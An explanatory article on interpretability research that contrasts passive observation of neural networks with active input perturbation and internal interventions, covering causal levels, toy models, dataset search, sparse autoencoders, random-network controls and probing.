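# Passive and active interpretability: observing a trained model versus perturbing its inputs

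## What is the difference between observing a model and perturbing its inputs?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained machine-learning model arrives at its outputs. Most of these models are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numerical weights adjusted during training rather than rules written by a programmer. To learn what a network does, a researcher can run it on ordinary inputs, such as photographs or web text, and record its internal activity and outputs. The researcher can also change the inputs, or build new ones, and measure how the network responds. The two approaches can give different answers about the same network, and each has its critics.

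### The network as a function

A network computes in stages. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small one as

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂),

where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the hidden activations and Y is the output. An activation is the number that a unit inside the network produces for a given input. "Unit" is a loose word on purpose. It can mean a single neuron, a channel (a group of neurons that apply the same detector across an image), a direction in the space of activations, or a latent of a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network trained to rewrite the activations of the first as a few active entries from a large dictionary.

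For a given input, the network produces the same activations and the same output every time. (Language models usually pick each next word at random, but the network computes the probabilities deterministically.) An interpretability researcher can therefore rerun the same system on the same input with exactly one thing changed, which a doctor or an economist cannot do.

The gradient of an output with respect to the input is a list of slopes, one for each input number. Each slope is the rate at which the output would change if that number alone changed by a tiny amount. Backpropagation computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network, so nobody has to change each number and measure the result.

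### Passive methods, active methods and internal interventions

A passive method, as used here, records activations or outputs on ordinary data without changing the inputs or the model. Examples include collecting the sentences in a corpus that most strongly activate a neuron, and training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the recorded activations.

An active method changes or constructs inputs and measures how the model responds. Activation maximisation is active because it searches for an input that makes a chosen unit respond as strongly as possible. Many attribution methods are also active because they score the parts of an input by altering them.

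An internal intervention directly changes a model's activations during a run, for instance by setting a neuron to zero or replacing its value with the one it had on another input. It needs a separate name because it perturbs the model's computation but can leave the input unchanged.

The terms "listening" and "prodding" borrow from neuroscience. An experimenter can place an electrode beside a nerve cell to record when it fires, or pass current through the electrode to stimulate the cell and see what follows. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares having a language model's full weights and activations to having a perfect map of a person's brain with a separate electrode on every neuron, and compares editing the weights to extremely precise brain surgery. In this analogy, electrical stimulation corresponds to intervening inside the model. Active methods are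 more like sensory experiments, in which the experimenter designs an artificial picture or sound and records how the cells respond.

Choosing natural inputs from a corpus is passive, even when the selection is narrow. For example, a researcher might search a million sentences for the twenty that most excite a neuron. Those twenty will be quite unlike average text, which limits what they show about typical behaviour, but the method is still passive because people wrote the sentences for other purposes. It becomes active when the researcher edits one of them.

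Reading a model's weights involves no input, so strictly it meets neither definition. It resembles the passive methods because it changes nothing, but it goes further than they do because the weights determine the model's response to every possible input, including inputs that no dataset contains. Reading the weights is enough to understand a network that has three of them, but the weights of a large network, though all readable, "don't add up to an explanation", as Quanta Magazine puts it.

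A gradient is the hardest of the three to classify, because it describes the effect of an infinitesimal change of input, but the researcher computes it at an ordinary input without running the model on any other. Gradients with respect to the input count as active here, as the limiting case of a very small perturbation, because they provide information that ordinary data can lack. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that ordinary prompts determine a model's response only along the variation those prompts contain. Two response functions can agree on all the recorded data and have any slope along a direction that the data never explore, and a gradient supplies the missing slope. Their theorem concerns edits to activations, but the reasoning also applies to inputs. In their experiments on four pairs of language model and sparse autoencoder,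 gradients correctly predicted whether switching off a single latent would raise or lower the output in 91 to 97% of the cases where it had an effect. Predictions from a probe, which rely on correlations in the data, got the direction right in 17 to 35%.

### Competing vocabularies

This terminology is not standard, and papers mostly use "observational" and "interventional" (or "causal") instead. For example, *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) distinguishes between information that can be observed in activations and information that the model causally uses.

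The interpretability literature already uses "passive" and "active" in a different sense. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) calls an approach passive if it starts from a trained network, and active if it changes the architecture or the training process to make the network easier to interpret, most often by adding a penalty term to the training objective. Surveys and papers on computer vision have kept this usage. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) classifies perturbation methods as passive because they leave the model unchanged. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (Formby, Wang and Smith, 2026) does the same with occlusion, which covers one patch of an image after another and measures how far the model's confidence falls. Occlusion is clearly active by the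 definitions above.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) uses the term "intervention" only for methods that perturb the model's components. Activation maximisation, which the paper calls feature visualisation, does not change the components, so the paper classifies it as observational, along with probes, even though its inputs are synthetic. The table shows how three schemes classify the same procedures.

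| Procedure | Usage here | Zhang and colleagues | Bereska and Gavves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting dataset examples | passive | passive | observation |
| Training a probe | passive | passive | observation |
| Activation maximisation | active | passive | observation |
| Overwriting activations during a run | internal intervention | passive | intervention |
| Changing the training to get a more interpretable network | neither | active | intrinsic method |

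Even a single paper can draw the line between observation and intervention inconsistently. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) classes a change of prompt as an intervention, but classes attribution as merely associational, including LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that query the model on altered inputs. Its reason is that these methods do not intervene on the process that generates the data. That is true, but they do intervene on the model's input, which is the relevant intervention for a question about the model.

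### Three levels of causal question

To judge what conclusions a piece of evidence can support, interpretability researchers often use a hierarchy that the computer scientist Judea Pearl set out for causal questions in general. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) gives its three levels. Association (seeing) covers questions that statistics of the data alone can answer. Intervention (doing) covers questions about the effect of an action, such as what would happen if we doubled the price. Counterfactual questions ask what would have happened in a particular case had someone acted differently. Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. For example, if a shop has never changed its prices, its sales records can't show what doubling them would do without further assumptions, however many records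 there are.

Joshi and colleagues illustrate the levels with refusal, which is when a language model declines a harmful request. Here h is the activations at some layer and y is whether the model refuses.

At the level of association, we ask whether a layer's activations h predict refusal y across ordinary prompts, meaning that p(y | h) differs from p(y). If they do, refusal can be decoded from that layer. This doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because something earlier in the network may cause both the activations and the refusal, even if the activations themselves have no effect on refusal.

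At the level of intervention, the researcher overwrites h with a chosen value h̃ and looks at p(y | do(h := h̃)), where "do" means the value was set rather than just observed. If the refusal rate changes, then intervening at this layer affects refusal under the tested conditions. This doesn't prove that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, because other routes through the network may produce the same effect. It also doesn't show that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past the model's refusals).

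A counterfactual question starts from one particular failure. For example, if a model complied with a harmful request, we might ask what change to its activations would have made it refuse. The answer supports a claim about that run only, and applying it to other prompts requires further assumptions about how the network is structured.

Their example manipulates activations, but the ladder applies to inputs in the same way. Passive methods, such as logging what a model does with the prompts users happen to send, yield associations, p(y | x). Active methods, such as rewriting a prompt and running the model again, yield the effects of interventions on the input, p(y | do(x = x′)).

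Counterfactual claims, the top rung, are more contentious. Joshi and colleagues argue that these claims mostly cannot be established, because overwriting an activation does not show which background factors the researcher should hold fixed. This seems too pessimistic for claims about the network itself. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* describes the input as the only outside factor, so rerunning the same input with one activation altered does show what the network would have output. Their caution is more justified for claims about concepts, such as "had the model not recognised the request as harmful…", because researchers must first show that the change to the activations corresponds to that change in the concept and to nothing else.

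In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as making a stronger causal claim than their methods support. They attribute this more to the young field's unsettled terminology than to unreliable results.

### Four models that agree on all the data

A very small example shows why the gap between association and intervention does not close with more data. Suppose a model takes two inputs, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and in the data the two are always equal. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this set-up with a model that simply outputs its first input. Now put three rivals beside it:

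- y = a
- y = b
- y = ReLU(a + b − 1), where ReLU returns its argument if that is positive and 0 otherwise; on these inputs this is logical AND
- y = min(1, a + b), which on these inputs is logical OR

| Input (a, b) | Occurs in the data? | y = a | y = b | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | no | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | no | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

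All four models give the same outputs on (0, 0) and (1, 1), the only inputs that occur in the data. On (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first model outputs 1 and 0, the second outputs 0 and 1, AND outputs 0 and 0, and OR outputs 1 and 1, so querying a model on both inputs identifies which of the four it is.

Recording a network's activations does not necessarily help a passive observer tell these models apart. The models y = a, y = b and AND can each be built as a network with one hidden neuron, which computes ReLU(a), ReLU(b) or ReLU(a + b − 1) respectively. In all three networks that neuron outputs 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1), the only inputs in the data, so the activation records are identical too. Other models besides the original four also fit the data, because b − a is zero on both inputs and adding any multiple of it to any of the four leaves the outputs there unchanged. For example, adding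 b − a to y = a gives y = b, and adding half of it gives (a + b)/2, which returns one half on both missing inputs. This is a two-dimensional version of the construction behind the theorem of Guo and colleagues.

The example also shows the difference between seeing and setting. Take the model y = a, with both data points equally common. When b is observed to be 1, a is also 1, so the average output is 1. If a researcher instead sets b to 1 and lets a vary as usual, the average output is one half, and setting b to 0 gives the same average. So b predicts the output perfectly but has no effect on it. Switching b from 0 to 1 in the same way raises the average output by 1 for y = b and by one half for AND and OR. To get these averages, however, the researcher must feed in (1, 0) and (0, 1).

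A gradient at one ordinary input can tell all four models apart without testing them on an unusual input. At (1, 1), which does occur, the slopes with respect to a and b are (1, 0) for y = a, (0, 1) for y = b, (1, 1) for AND and (0, 0) for OR. But these slopes describe a model's behavior only near that input. The OR model has zero slope in both directions at (1, 1), yet its output falls to 0 when both inputs do. A gradient also depends on how the formula behaves between the values that the inputs can actually take. For example, y = a² gives the same answers as y = a on all four binary inputs, but its slope at a = 1 is 2 instead of 1.

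Real networks get into the same position. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) built images of three handwritten digits in coloured ink. One digit acts as a pointer. If it is small (below 5), it selects the left digit, and otherwise it selects the right one. The correct label is 1 if the selected digit is large. In the training images, large digits are close to red and small ones close to green, so a rule based on shape and a rule based on colour give every image the same label. Ordinary image classifiers trained on up to 60,000 of these images made no errors on held-out images. When the researchers edited a single digit, for instance by recolouring it, the networks disagreed with the shape rule on 26% of the edits. The colour rule disagrees with the shape rule just as often, and the researchers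 conclude that the networks had learned colour.

More images of the same kind would not have exposed this. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error of anyone who predicts the effects of interventions from observation alone, and the bound does not shrink to zero as the sample grows. In the toy example, the models y = a and y = b give opposite answers on both missing inputs, so an observer's predictions there will be wrong at least half the time for one of them. Different data does help. When the researchers gave one digit in ten a random colour, mismatches appeared in the training images, and with enough images the networks' disagreement with the shape rule fell to 3%. The toy example's perfect correlation is an extreme case, and a passive method has more evidence to use when ordinary data occasionally break the correlation.

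Researchers disagree about whether an answer at (1, 0) explains anything about the model in ordinary use. Janzing and colleagues argue that an algorithm's inputs cause its output, regardless of how the corresponding features are related in the real world. On their view, to find out whether b matters, one should set b and draw a from its usual distribution, even if this produces impossible pairs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) objects that this forces a model to extrapolate to inputs unlike any it was trained on, and calls the practice "inherently misleading". In its example, a model has three features, and the third is the product of the other two. Setting the first feature to 0 in the case (2, 3, 6) gives (0, 3, 6), which is an impossible combination.

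The four models give reasons both for and against perturbing inputs. Someone who only observes outputs on the data cannot tell which of the four they have, so they will not know what it will do if a and b ever differ. But as long as a and b stay equal, the four behave identically, and testing (1, 0) only shows what happens in a case that never arises. Trained networks add a difficulty that the toy models are too simple to have. A network's response to a strange input may come from computations that it does not use on ordinary inputs, and the response alone does not show whether it does.

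## What do the inputs that naturally excite a unit reveal about it?

Researchers who use only ordinary inputs avoid triggering computations the model would otherwise never use. Their main tool is dataset search, in which they find the inputs in a large collection that activate a unit most strongly and look for what those inputs have in common. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) calls this the standard approach for finding out what a direction inside a language model responds to.

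### Searching a dataset

A search has five steps:

1. Run the model over a corpus of text or images.
2. Record the activation of every unit of interest at every position, meaning each image region or each token (a word or a piece of one). For a direction v in activation space, the activation is the dot product ⟨h, v⟩, where h is the list of activations at that layer.
3. Rank the inputs by activation and keep the top ten or twenty for each unit.
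4. Describe what they share.
5. Use the description to predict which inputs in a held-out part of the corpus activate the unit, and compare the predictions with the recorded activations.

Without the fifth step, the description is a guess based on a handful of inputs out of perhaps millions. For example, *Group-SAE* (2024) picked 64 latents at random from each sparse autoencoder and recorded their activations over 10 million tokens. It then based each description on twenty 32-token snippets, ten that activated the latent and ten drawn at random.

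### Network Dissection

For image classifiers, *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the person who describes the top examples with a calculation. It introduced Broden, a set of images with labels for nearly 1,200 visual concepts, from "cat" and "leg" to textures and colours. Most of the labels mark individual pixels. In this method, a unit is a channel, which produces a coarse map of activations across each image.

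For each unit k, the method first finds the threshold T_k that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. It then enlarges the activation map to the size of the image x and marks the region M_k(x) where the activation reaches the threshold. Finally, it compares this region with the region L_c(x) that carries the label for concept c, using the ratio of their intersection to their union over the whole dataset:

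IoU(k, c) = Σₓ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σₓ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

A score of 1 would mean that the unit is strongly active everywhere the concept appears and nowhere else. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeds 0.04, which for two regions of equal size corresponds to an overlap of about 8%. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that this threshold is surprisingly low, and that even in the network with the most detectors only a small fraction of units pass it. Scores are low partly because the active region covers only about 0.5% of the positions, so a concept that fills 10% of the image area can't score much above 0.05, even if every active position falls inside it.

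Bau and colleagues also showed raters the image patches that most excited a unit and asked whether a given phrase described most of them. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of the descriptions written by other people. In the first layer, those figures were 37% and 82%. Broden has few labels for the simple patterns that early layers respond to, and a unit whose concept is missing from the labels gets a low score however clear-cut its behaviour is. *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (2021) describes an extension that searches over logical combinations of labels, so that a unit can count as a detector for "car or bus", for example.

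The researchers also tested whether single units are the right thing to label. They rotated the space spanned by one layer's 256 channels, so that each new unit was a random mixture of the old ones. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo it, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. In this network, at least, individual channels matched human concepts far better than random directions did.

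### Sparse autoencoders and automated descriptions

Single neurons in language models are often less tidy, with one neuron responding to several unrelated things. A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover those directions. Given an activation vector x, it computes

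z = f(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec,

where z is a long list of latents, f is a function that sets most of them to zero, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x. In the standard version, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, which rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total activity of the latents. The SAEs in Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, turn the 2,304 activations at one layer of Google's small model Gemma 2 2B into 73,728 latents, of which between 80 and 320 are active on a typical token.

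Describing 73,728 latents by hand is impractical, so researchers give each latent's top examples to a language model and ask it for a description. A group at OpenAI introduced the procedure in 2023, using GPT-4 to describe the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2 XL. A second model, the scorer, tests each description in one of three ways.

- **Simulation:** the scorer reads the description and predicts the activation on every token of some text. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.
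- **Detection:** the scorer reads whole passages and judges which of them activate the unit.
- **Fuzzing:** the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description.

Korznikov and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe each of 200 latents from up to 15 of the latent's top passages. They then used detection to test each description on 50 passages that activated the latent at various strengths and 50 that did not. For one widely used type of SAE, the scorer was right 90% of the time.

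High scores of this kind may result from how researchers build the test passages. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests for 500 latents of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE latents. The site cuts its activating examples as 17-token windows around the strongest activation, so in 91% of them the peak falls on the ninth token. A rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on active and inactive examples) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for language models that read the descriptions. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code, and the rule's score drops to 0.880 if the marks on inactive examples fall at random positions. A second rule, which only counts the marks regardless of position,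 scored 0.969.

The scorers may not have relied on the centre rule, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer (16 per scorer). But if a scorer can pass the test using the rule alone, passing doesn't show that the description is good. Chen therefore built a cleaner simulation test, using natural text cut at random places. On this test, a commercial model called Jev reached a correlation of 0.331 with the correct descriptions and 0.013 with descriptions shuffled between latents. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 and 0.019. So the descriptions carry information about when latents fire, although these correlations leave most of the variation in activation unexplained.

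### Weak activations

The top twenty examples show only a unit's strongest activations, and the unit may behave differently in the rest of its range. In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) studied a neuron in the language model Pythia-12B that appears to detect phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". Such phrases account for almost all of its activations above 5, but many other kinds of text also activate it below 5. Someone who read only the top examples would be wrong about much of the neuron's activity, and later layers receive the weaker activations too.

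For this reason, many studies now sample from the whole range. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), on SAEs for medical text, bases each description on 40 examples from different quantiles of activation. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, combines the top-activating passages with others sampled in proportion to their activation, but it tests each latent on only two passages of each kind, along with ten random ones. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) uses no descriptions. Instead, a language model sees five passages and has to pick out the one that does not activate the latent. The study reports accuracy separately for each tenth of the activation range, so readers can identify latents that are interpretable only at their highest activations.

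A description based on the top examples tends to be too narrow, because it leaves out inputs that activate the unit weakly. It can also be too broad, if the unit stays inactive on most instances of the concept. The fifth step of the search can catch both errors, but only if the held-out examples include weak activations and inactive passages that resemble the active ones. Random inactive passages are usually about something else, so even a vague description will separate them from the active ones well enough.

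### The same neuron in different corpora

Sampling the whole range of activations does not help if the corpus is narrow. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) ranked sentences by how strongly they activated neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, a language model from Google. The top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described characters pulling objects out of coats and briefcases. Each list on its own suggested a clear meaning for the neuron.

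To see how common this was, the researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through the model. Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction in activation space, or a random draw. The table gives the share of sets in which both annotators found a pattern.

| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
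|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% |

Random draws rarely showed a pattern, so the patterns were not simply imaginary. But they changed with the corpus, and the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the geometry of the activations. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, which form clusters. The sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to come from the same cluster, and so are similar to each other. Each corpus also occupies its own region of the space, so the cluster furthest along a given direction changes with the corpus. The regions are distinct enough that a linear classifier can identify which corpus a sentence came from. Some of the patterns may also reflect how readily annotators see patterns, since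 one annotator found them at nearly three times the rate of another.

Random directions lost most of their meaning in Network Dissection's rotation experiment, which seems to contradict this result, but that experiment used a much stricter test. Network Dissection requires a unit's active region to match one labelled concept over an entire dataset, while Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators only had to notice something that at least three of ten sentences shared. The annotators' task is also closer to what a person does when browsing top examples.

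BERT has some directions with a stable meaning. Within a single corpus, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23 to 30% of the neuron–word pairs tested. Only 1.9% of pairs did so in all four corpora, but chance alone would produce a steady trend in even one corpus just 1.7% of the time, so most of the trends that hold in all four are probably real.

They advise repeating any dataset search on several corpora. A single varied corpus may serve the same purpose. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) takes its examples from the Pile, a collection of smaller text datasets, and checks that each neuron's top examples come from at least two of them. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum only in one kind of text. The original experiment was also limited, because it used one activation vector per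 sentence, from the last layer of one model, and the researchers looked at earlier layers only informally.

### Correlated features and rare triggers

No dataset search can separate two features that always occur together in the corpus, just as a and b were inseparable in the toy models with two equal inputs. Joshi and colleagues give the example of sentiment and topic, and Cardoso and colleagues mention a concept that appears only in texts in one language. Suppose all the legal text in a corpus is French. A latent that fires on it might respond to law, to French or to the combination, and a description that names any of the three would pass a held-out test on the same corpus. Adding English contracts and French recipes would distinguish these possibilities, but the researcher must first suspect the confusion and find such texts.

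Searching a dataset for inputs that excite a unit can also miss rare triggers. Thompson and colleagues found that the "example" neuron responds strongly to the misspelling "exmaple", and that it responds even more strongly to odd combinations such as "i.e. for example" than to either phrase alone. They found these triggers by constructing prompts, and estimate that a search would need a very large dataset to find the misspelling. A trigger that occurs once in a billion tokens has about a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of 10 million tokens.

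Standard procedures also deliberately discard rare units, because writing a description requires examples. *Resurrecting the Salmon* skips any latent with fewer than 250 examples in 49 million tokens. The SAE may also never have learned the rare features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some thousands of times more frequent than others, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost entirely the most frequent ones. This bias is a serious problem for anyone looking for a behaviour that a model shows only in unusual circumstances.

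### Good scores from random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a description that predicts a latent's activity on new text shows that the model has learned the concept. They trained SAEs on transformers (the type of network behind most language models) from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised copies of them. One kind of copy had random numbers with the same mean and variance in place of all the trained weights. Another kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token at the input, and randomised everything else. A third was the model before training. For each SAE, the researchers had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 latents and score the descriptions by fuzzing.

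In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. But scores fell to near chance in a control that used the trained model and replaced each token with a new random vector, so that the same word had a different vector every time it appeared.

The control suggests that the good scores come from latents that fire on a single word. An SAE can find such latents even in a network with random weights, because the network still gives similar activations to every occurrence of the same word. In the untrained model, for instance, one latent fired on "trainers", whether the text was about shoes, tennis coaches or medical simulators. Such a latent is easy to describe, and its score is accurate because the description correctly predicts new activations, but we can't infer from the score that training produced a concept.

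Heap and colleagues measured the difference with the entropy of each latent's activation over tokens, H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ, where pₜ is token t's share of the latent's total activation in its top examples. The entropy is zero if the latent fires on only one token. It rose in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if latents there stood for more abstract things, but stayed low in the randomised models. Unlike the randomised models, the trained model also had latents that fired on many different words and still matched their descriptions.

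Earlier work had found clearer differences between trained and random transformers. In a 2023 study by Anthropic, description scores separated the two well, but the models had only one layer. Heap and colleagues likewise found relatively low scores for random versions of their smallest models, and the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew. Another group found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that useful chess concepts such as a knight fork need not correspond to anything sparse in the input, whereas in language the individual words are already sparse and meaningful. They accept that SAEs may find more in trained models than in random ones, and claim only that the average score fails to show it.

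Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE and left the model intact. In their most quoted comparison, the normal SAE had a description score of 0.90, and one whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting values scored 0.88. This result is less damaging to SAEs than it sounds, because each direction could still turn by up to 37 degrees (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8) and the encoder could learn freely. The description score depends on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, so freezing the encoder is the harder test. With a random encoder, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7. Training evidently matters for the scores, though random projections still do surprisingly well.

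The usual remedy is to run the same procedure on a case where it should fail and report both scores, though what this rules out depends on the case chosen. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-imaging study that found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish, proposes making this comparison a routine statistical test. Besides fully random weights, it suggests randomising one block of the network or using a partly trained copy, to see at what point an effect appears.

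| Comparison | A clearly higher real score rules out that |
|---|---|
| Shuffled descriptions (Chen) | any plausible description would have scored as well |
| Rules that ignore the description (Chen) | the layout of the test gave away the answers |
| SAE with random parts (Korznikov and colleagues) | a large enough random dictionary would do |
| Model with random weights (Heap and colleagues) | the text and the architecture alone produced the result |

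Even a description that passes all four tells us only what activates the unit, which Joshi and colleagues class as associational evidence.

### What a search costs

Running a model over a large corpus takes a lot of compute, but recording more units adds little. One pass can serve every neuron and latent in a layer, which is how a site like Neuronpedia can offer examples for so many. A new direction, such as one that a probe has just found, or a combination of units that nobody recorded, requires another search. Cardoso and colleagues consider a search for each of these prohibitive. They instead construct a prompt that excites the direction, which took about 80 seconds per attempt on one graphics processor. If a scan of the corpus took ten hours on the same machine, it would take as long as 450 attempts, so constructing prompts would be faster than a scan for a handful of directions but slower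 for thousands.

Storing the activations avoids the second scan, because the response of any new direction in a recorded layer can then be computed as a dot product. But stored activations take up a lot of disk space. At two bytes per number, one layer of Gemma 2 2B over 10 million tokens takes up about 46 gigabytes. A corpus a hundred times larger would need 4.6 terabytes for that layer alone, and would still miss many rare triggers.

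## Does information that can be read from activations matter to the model?

In a dataset search, the researcher starts with a unit and looks for a concept that describes it, whereas in probing, the researcher starts with a concept, such as whether a film review is positive, and looks for a direction in activation space that predicts it. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

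### How a linear probe works

1. Run the model on labelled inputs and record the activations h at one layer.
2. Fit p(label | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Training chooses the weights w and the offset b that make the correct labels as probable as possible.
3. Measure the probe's accuracy on held-out inputs.
4. Compare that accuracy with always guessing the most common label, and repeat for the other layers.

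The third step is essential. The base version of BERT has 768 activations per layer, so a linear probe on 900 sentences has almost as many weights as examples. It could almost certainly fit all 900 even if the labels came from coin tosses, but it would then be right only half the time on new sentences.

Researchers usually keep the probe linear because a more powerful classifier might compute the property instead of reading it from the activations. If the activations identify every word in a sentence, a large enough network could parse the sentence from them, whether or not BERT had. But linear probes miss some information. Suppose a property holds when exactly one of two activations is on. No linear probe can get more than three of the four combinations right, although the model's next layers could easily compute the property. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the information is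 absent.

A probe's weights are also easy to misread. Suppose one activation equals the label plus some noise, and a second equals that noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so the two weights are equal in size even though the second activation is unrelated to the label.

### Control tasks and random networks

Held-out accuracy can still mislead, because the same words turn up in the training and test sentences. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang measured this with control tasks. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict these labels from the activations. A probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. They proposed reporting a probe's selectivity, which is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Probes with a hidden layer were much less selective than linear ones, even where both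 were about equally accurate on the real task.

Another control randomises the network's weights while keeping the labels the same. Early studies found that probes can do surprisingly well on randomised networks. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a probe on a BERT with random weights predicted the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences with nontrivial accuracy. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so the average over a sentence reflects its words, and a probe can learn how "awful" shifts that average. Sparse autoencoders get good scores on random transformers for much the same reason.

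The paper proposes a test based on this comparison. Train the probe on the real network and call its accuracy T. Then randomise the network B times, train a new probe each time, and compute

p = (1 + number of random networks whose probe scores at least T) / (B + 1).

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The researchers applied the test to three properties.

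- **Sentiment (BERT, 1,000 sentences):** every layer of the trained network beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. The gap did widen towards the later layers.
- **Parts of speech (BERT, 500 sentences):** only the middle layers beat the random networks.
- **Locations of places (Pythia-160m):** here the random copies kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained network's last layers did clearly better than the random ones.

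The sentiment result doesn't show that BERT lacks information about sentiment. Counting words already works fairly well on film reviews, and averaging the activations over each sentence suits word-counting methods, so a benefit from training was hard to show on this task. The test separates what the layers compute from what was already available in the words. The paper suggests adding a task whose answer can't be read linearly from the words.

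### Encoded but unused

A probe that passes the randomisation test may still have found information that the rest of the network doesn't use. For example, suppose a network has two hidden neurons, h₁ = a and h₂ = b, and its output is h₁. A probe for b will be perfectly accurate, but changing h₂ doesn't change the output.

In a 2021 paper, Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a property such as verb tense had no bearing on the answer. Probes could still recover the property, partly because the pretrained word embeddings already contained it.

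To find out whether a model uses a property, one can remove it and see what changes. Yanai Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021 with amnesic probing, which is an internal intervention. They trained a linear probe for a property and deleted its direction from the activations:

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w.

They then trained a new probe on what was left, deleted that direction as well, and continued until no linear probe could find the property. Finally, they ran the rest of BERT on the edited activations and measured how much its word predictions worsened, compared with deleting the same number of random directions. How well a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much the model's predictions depended on it.

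Amnesic probing also has limits. Deleting a direction also removes anything correlated with the property along that direction, so a drop in performance may come from losing something else. And the model may still encode the property in a nonlinear form that the linear probes couldn't detect.

### The logit lens and latent reasoning

A probe needs labels and training. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs neither. At its final layer, a language model multiplies the activations by a matrix W_U to give every token in its vocabulary a score, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies this last step to an earlier layer ℓ:

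p_ℓ = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ)),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling. This works because each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running total, called the residual stream, so the intermediate activations have roughly the same format as the final ones. A later variant, the tuned lens, fits a small correction for each layer.

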